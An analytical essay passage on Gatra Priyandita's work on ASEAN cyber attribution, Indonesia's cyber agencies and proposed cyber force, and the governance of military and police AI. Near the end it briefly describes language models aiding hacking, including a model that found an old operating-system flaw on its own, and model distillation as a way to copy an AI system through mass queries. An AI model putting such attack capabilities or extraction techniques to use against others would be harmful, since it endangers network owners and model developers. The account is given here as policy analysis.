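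He therefore wants Southeast Asian states to build a collective ability to attribute attacks. He concedes that this is the most demanding thing one could ask of them, since ASEAN works by consensus and its members have very different relations with China. He proposes that they start with technical work by pooling threat intelligence and forensic expertise and agreeing on a voluntary standard of evidence. He argues that this would be useful even if they never issued a joint accusation. They could then practise attribution privately, beginning with criminals and proxy groups. Two countries, or a few willing ones, could go ahead without waiting for all eleven members.

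Priyandita also argues that attributing an attack does not settle how to hold the attacker accountable, so he wants states to agree in advance on a graduated set of responses, from diplomatic protests and joint statements to coordinated indictments. The injured state could act alone or with partners, depending on how serious the incident was.

This is a fuller answer to the sceptics than the Strategist article gives. Shared forensics would address the lack of evidence, and agreed penalties would address, at least in principle, the complaint that naming attackers achieves nothing. But penalties would bring back the political difficulty, because indicting Chinese hackers would provoke Beijing more than a statement would. Beginning with proxy groups may not avoid this problem. States use proxies so that they can deny involvement, and once investigators have identified a group, the obvious next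 question is who directs it. Purely criminal cases are safer but would give governments little practice in confronting a state. The technical stage has the best prospects and requires the least agreement.

### Indonesia's civilian cyber defences

Such a scheme would depend on national agencies that can investigate an attack, and Indonesia's main agency is weak. Priyandita wrote the essay on Indonesia in *Cyber Resilience in the Indo-Pacific* (2025), a roundtable by Nachiappan, Basu and colleagues published by an American research institute. He concludes that Indonesia has enough capacity to resist attacks but struggles to recover from them and adapt.

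He attributes this to limited awareness, a shortage of money and skilled people, and unclear laws. A senior official told him in 2024 that some government agencies used pirated software, which does not receive security updates. Banks were the only companies that had to submit annual cyber security assessments. The National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN) sets standards for the rest of government, but its legal standing is weak, as Putri and colleagues also noted. Its budget fell from more than 2.2 trillion rupiah in 2019 to 771 billion in 2024. The essay gives the 2024 budget as almost US$500 million, but at the exchange rate it uses for the cost of cybercrime, the correct figure is roughly US$50 million.

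Indonesian cyber diplomacy is also understaffed, with a few officials handling it in a foreign ministry directorate that also covers arms control. In January 2024, Priyandita and Habib's *Indonesia needs a cyber ambassador, but that is not all* called for a dedicated envoy and urged Jakarta to promote its idea of technological neutrality more actively. But neutrality in buying equipment may have drawbacks. In the roundtable essay, Priyandita warns that Indonesia's wide use of Huawei and ZTE equipment could make the United States and Australia less willing to share valuable intelligence with it.

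### The military cyber unit and the proposed cyber force

The Indonesian armed forces (TNI) have had their own cyber unit, Satsiber, since 2017. Priyandita and Christian Guntur Lebang, an Indonesian defence commentator, examined it in "Indonesia's cyber soldiers: Armed without a compass", which The Strategist published on 10 April 2025. In a 2026 conference paper, *A Comprehensive Cyber Defense Framework for the Indonesian National Armed Forces*, Shives and Fatahillah draw on the article for its findings that the unit had roughly 150 to 200 personnel, concentrated on protecting the military's own networks, and had no doctrine for cyber operations. They consider the missing doctrine Indonesia's most critical problem, because the countries they studied had defined the purpose of their cyber forces before or while creating them.

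The unit may be smaller than that estimate. Four months later, Lebang (2025) wrote in *Indonesia's cyber force debate misses the real battle* that the unit had filled only 35.9 per cent of its 179 posts, or about 64. The earlier range is close to the unit's planned size.

Some Indonesian politicians wanted to go much further and create a cyber force as a fourth service beside the army, navy and air force. Andi Widjajanto, then head of a state institute for defence studies, proposed this in 2023 after Singapore set up a similar service. In September 2024, the commander of the Indonesian armed forces (TNI) said President Joko Widodo had ordered him to form one, according to The Jakarta Post's *TNI ordered to create cyber force* (2024).

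The security case drew on a series of attacks on state institutions. In June 2024 ransomware disabled a national data centre, disrupting more than 200 government agencies and forcing immigration officers to process passports by hand. Shives and Fatahillah found no public evidence that the military had helped with the response, although they believe it had relevant skills. Supporters also argued that defence alone was no longer enough. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Indonesia Needs Offensive Cyber Defence Posture*, for example, argues that a reactive strategy cannot withstand capable state-backed hackers.

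A new service would not by itself have fixed the failures of June 2024, because agencies had ignored BSSN's rules on backups and BSSN could not compel them to comply. The Strategist's *Indonesia's new cyber force needs to be planned, not rushed* warns that the force would be a "hollow shell" without enough people and could take money from weapons the TNI already lacked. The TNI's commander planned to recruit civilian specialists and later approved a shortened training course for them.

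Rights activists quoted in The Jakarta Post's *TNI seeks to turn cyber experts into soldiers* (2025) objected for a different reason, fearing that the state could use a cyber force for repression. Under President Suharto, the armed forces had a "dual function" that gave them a role in politics and civilian administration as well as defence, and reformers spent the years after 1998 removing it.

On 5 August 2025 the defence minister, Sjafrie Sjamsoeddin, announced that the government would strengthen Satsiber instead of creating a separate cyber service. According to Lebang, President Prabowo Subianto had never shown much interest in a separate service. But the decision did not settle the argument about the military's role in civilian life, because parliament had already added cyber operations to the TNI's non-combat duties in March. A draft cyber security law went further. That October, The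 Jakarta Post's *Democracy firewall* (2025) pointed out that Article 56 of the draft would let the military investigate cybercrime alongside the police.

The defence ministry denied that the new duties allowed the armed forces to spy on civilians, according to RRI's *Defense Ministry : Armed Forces' Domain to Manage Cyber Defense* (2025). By September, however, the human rights group Setara was accusing the TNI of patrolling the internet for civil society activism (Indoleft, *TNI's cyber patrols exceeding mandate, talking over law enforcement*, 2025). A TNI spokesman replied that cyber threats are borderless and that foreign attacks cannot easily be told apart from domestic ones (Aswara, *TNI responds to civil coalition criticism*, 2025). That is often true at the start of an investigation, and it is also why critics want firm limits, since a military that cannot tell the two apart has a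 reason to monitor both.

The doctrinal gap that Priyandita and Lebang identified therefore matters whether or not Indonesia creates a separate force. Without a doctrine, it is hard to say how many specialists the TNI needs or where its job should end, although a doctrine would protect civilians only if the law also restricted what the unit could do. In *Indonesia's cyber coordinator*, published in The Interpreter, Fatahillah observes that the 2025 law gives the military a cyber mandate without defining when it may act or how it should work with BSSN.

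Shives and Fatahillah propose a military task force that could help civilian agencies in an emergency, but only if a civilian-led crisis centre requested it and BSSN authorised it. Offensive operations would need the president's approval, and parliament would receive quarterly briefings. The plan is untested, and it would give authority over soldiers to BSSN, an underfunded agency that could not enforce its own backup rules.

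## Views on artificial intelligence in the military and the police

Priyandita argues that Southeast Asian governments should hold their own soldiers and police to the restraint they ask of other states. He makes this argument in his fullest statement on artificial intelligence, the Fulcrum essay *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*. The essay is dated 4 June 2024 in the Centre for International Law's *ASEAN News Update June 2024*.

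### The argument and its examples

In mid-2024, governments were holding frequent summits on military AI, but talks on binding limits were going slowly. A UN group of governmental experts had met regularly since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Pacific Forum (2024) reported that the group had agreed on guiding principles in 2019, but that major powers still disagreed about whether a new treaty was needed. In March 2024 they were also arguing over how to interpret a mandate to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

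Priyandita notes that ASEAN's members were calling for legal and normative limits on military AI, and that ASEAN was the only regional organisation that had endorsed the UN cyber norms in principle. He attributes that endorsement to a fear that other states' misuse of digital technology would hold back the region's digital growth. He argues that governments asking others to behave responsibly must show that they do so at home.

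Their armed forces were already acquiring the technology. Singapore showed autonomous ground vehicles and drones at a 2023 exercise in the United States. It was also developing autonomous submarines and other maritime systems, some with Australia, and using AI in training, logistics and intelligence collection. Indonesia was far behind but was acquiring 13 long-range radars with AI functions from Thales, a French defence company, and 12 surveillance and reconnaissance drones from Turkish Aerospace.

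Thai police were exploring AI for the Immigration Bureau's biometric identification system. They and Bangkok's city administration were also introducing cameras meant to identify pickpockets. The head of the Philippine police was considering a five-year plan for AI in policing. Priyandita expects "smart city" projects to spread such tools, because these projects often include sensors and biometric data collection for public security.

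Priyandita does not oppose military and police use of AI in principle. An undersea drone can scout in wartime without risking a submarine's crew, and AI may help governments monitor their waters and screen people at borders. But he warns that biased systems could treat ethnic minorities unfairly and that the same tools make mass surveillance possible. In war, reliance on AI can reduce human involvement in gathering and analysing information and in making decisions. He thinks this would make mistakes more likely and make it unclear who is responsible for them.

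The essay offers little evidence that security forces in the region have already caused such harm. Its examples of AI bias in Southeast Asia are flawed speech and image recognition and biased credit assessments, none of them tied to the police. Indonesia's radars and reconnaissance drones collect information rather than attack, so they are weak illustrations of his warning about force. The police systems are more pressing examples because they affect a country's own residents in peacetime.

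The argument from the cyber norms also has a gap. Most of these norms concern how states treat one another, although one asks states to respect human rights and privacy online. A government can therefore support a treaty on autonomous weapons and put cameras in its markets without contradicting itself. Priyandita's argument is stronger as a point about credibility, because other states have less reason to listen to ASEAN's appeals if its members will not say how their own forces use AI.

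### Rules and oversight at home

Priyandita wants governments to go beyond general principles such as privacy and write specific guidelines for the armed forces and police. The guidelines should comply with international law and set out the role of human agency in decisions, particularly on the use of force.

He does not define how much human involvement would be enough. In a 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, describes autonomy as a spectrum. Some weapons need a person's approval for every shot. Others choose the target but let a person abort the attack, and the most autonomous can select and strike targets without meaningful human input. A guideline that merely requires "human agency" could therefore allow a weapon that leaves its operator a few seconds to intervene. To be useful, the guidelines would have to specify what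 the operator must know and how much time the operator must have to decide.

Priyandita also recommends active oversight by parliamentarians, civil society and experts. He wants politicians to take more interest in privacy and data protection, and experts to help governments develop "indigenous principles" that reflect national values. He does not discuss the risk that a government could appeal to national values to defend intrusive surveillance, or say what access overseers should have to secret systems. Parliaments may also be unreliable overseers, since Indonesia's parliament gave the armed forces a loosely defined cyber role in 2025.

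His more modest proposal for the region is that governments begin talks on AI in the military and police, share good practice on oversight and become more open about what they use. Experts and civil society would take part. He concedes that this will be hard in a region where governments put sovereignty first.

### What ASEAN has done

ASEAN's digital ministers launched a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024, four months before the essay. Priyandita cites its principles, which include fairness, privacy, transparency and security. But the guide is voluntary and is meant for organisations that use AI for commercial and other non-military purposes, so it does little to answer his question about soldiers.

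ASEAN released a 52-page generative AI supplement to its AI guide at the digital ministers' meeting in Thailand on 17 January 2025, according to *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics covering Generative AI released*, a notice from the Singapore law firm Drew & Napier. Fong (2026), in *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, describes the two guides as frameworks for the responsible design, deployment and use of AI. ASEAN has also worked on an AI Safety Network, which Woo and Yeoh, in *The Balancing Act*, treat as part of an effort to strengthen regional coordination. They caution that the region's technical capacity in AI safety remains limited.

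ASEAN's defence ministers came closer to what Priyandita had asked for in February 2025, when they issued a joint statement on cooperation on AI in the defence sector. Later that year, ASEAN's foreign ministers welcomed the statement in their communiqué and expressed concern about the effects of autonomous weapons on regional and international stability. Ngô credits Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, with bringing military AI into the communiqué.

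Cooperation on defence AI does not necessarily bring more openness or restraint, however. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, discussed the ministers' cooperation partly in terms of what AI can do for armed forces. Its paper describes AI as a tool to augment human judgement, and cites an American plan for AI in cyber operations and China's use of DeepSeek's models in combat simulations. Defence ministries that see others moving ahead have more reason to share technical knowledge than to disclose how they use AI.

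Some of the discussion Priyandita wanted has taken place outside ministerial meetings. ISIS Malaysia's *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry* (2025) records a forum in Kuala Lumpur on 25 April 2025, where one question was how armed forces could better test and verify AI systems. The police also have a regional channel through an association of ASEAN police chiefs. David Martinez Vinluan, who heads its secretariat, had presented findings on AI in law enforcement at an international meeting in Singapore. But in remarks reproduced by ISIS Malaysia (2025), he was worried about criminals exploiting differences between national laws rather than officers misusing AI.

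### Binding or voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules point to the differences between ASEAN's members. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2025) wrote that a flexible framework lets each country adapt governance to its own readiness for AI and leaves room for innovation. A speaker quoted in *Advancing Responsible AI ASEAN’s Collective Approach*, an article from ASEAN's business advisory council (ASEAN-BAC), rejected a supranational authority and called for alignment "built through dialogue, not mandates".

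Elsewhere, governments have also managed to agree on voluntary commitments for military AI. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on its development and use, as ThePrint's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* (2024) reported. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. A column in Malay Mail (2026) accepted that a separate political declaration on military AI is not binding, that verification is difficult and that major powers remain divided, but argued that even imperfect norms can influence states over time.

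The National Bureau of Asian Research nevertheless thought that ASEAN should start considering binding law if it is serious about keeping technology safe and centred on people. If each country is left to set its own rules, countries may compete to have the weakest. Hazremi Hamid, an official at the ASEAN Secretariat, warned in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* that companies and "even state actors" can exploit the least regulated countries.

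Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) suggests learning from the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier systems. The Act would be a poor model for regulating military AI, because it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It is more relevant to the police, since it restricts their use of live facial recognition in public places.

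Ngô proposes a narrower treaty for weapons. It would ban systems that select and strike human targets without further oversight, and it would require a human veto over lethal action. States would notify one another of tests, set up a hotline for incidents and suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years. The treaty would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so willing states would not have to wait for the rest.

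Ngô's argument is partly geographic. Patrol ships already operate close together in the South China Sea, and soldiers, auxiliaries and civilians mix along land borders, where a machine could easily mistake one for another. Ngô also expects the region's armed forces to import most of their autonomous systems, along with foreign assumptions about when to use force. Without agreed limits, smaller states could have to fight at a pace set by others.

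Ngô's model is the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, because for more than 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997, none of the recognised nuclear powers signed the protocol that would have bound them to respect it. Compliance would also be harder to verify for autonomous weapons, because a software change can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one. A treaty could still restrain its members, but it would not protect them from a non-member with a larger navy.

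In his essay, Priyandita prefers guidelines and talks, and does not propose a regional treaty. That is probably realistic for the armed forces, but guidelines seem too weak for the police. A national parliament can pass a binding law on facial recognition without ASEAN's consent, so sovereignty, which makes regional talks difficult, is no obstacle to such a law.

### Language models and cyber attacks

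Priyandita also recommends that security forces prepare for AI-enabled attacks on themselves. He wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, marked a new era in cyber warfare because they would help states and other hackers breach networks. To show the region's exposure, he cited ASPI's finding that Southeast Asia accounted for 15 per cent of recorded cases in 2020.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports this warning. In April the American developer Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company's testers reported that, on its own and within hours, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in a security-hardened operating system. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the test did not measure how often states use such models against Southeast Asian targets.

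Priyandita offers little useful advice on countering the threat. He writes that regulations must address AI-enabled attacks, but foreign hackers will not obey such rules. His one example, a Philippine military ban on apps that use AI to generate personal portraits, might keep hostile actors from obtaining soldiers' photographs but would not stop an intrusion. His later research on Indonesia points to a more useful measure, replacing the pirated software that some government agencies run.

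### AI as a target of espionage

A later article in The Strategist, *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, is about the theft of AI. *Recent Articles*, an unofficial online reading list, lists Priyandita as its author and dates it to 10 March 2026. The attribution is plausible because the subject fits his work at ASPI, but it is based on that list.

The article argues that AI changes what spies try to steal and how they steal it. Hackers can use it to research targets, write convincing fraudulent emails and sort through stolen files. Companies' models and training data have also become worth stealing. A rival may be able to copy a model's abilities without breaking into a network, by sending the model a large number of questions and training its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation.

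The Strategist article recommends that governments treat AI-enabled economic espionage as a distinct national-security priority. It proposes that Australia's critical infrastructure rules cover the supply chains behind AI, including training data and cloud services. High-impact systems would face transparency requirements and audits that are stricter for more important systems. Companies would watch for unusual patterns of questions that might indicate distillation.

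The writer complains that debate about AI governance often focuses on safety, ethics or misinformation and pays far less attention to theft. Neither this article nor the Fulcrum essay takes a position on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on catastrophic risk from AI.

The monitoring proposal is practical, but the article is less convincing when it treats distillation as covered by the G20 commitment not to steal intellectual property. It concedes that distillation copies behaviour, not source material, which makes an ordinary infringement claim difficult. The commitment also concerns theft that states conduct or support, whereas a private company may distil a competitor's model for its own reasons.

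The Strategist notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. To invoke the G20 norm in such a case, governments would first have to agree that distillation is theft and show that a state was behind it.
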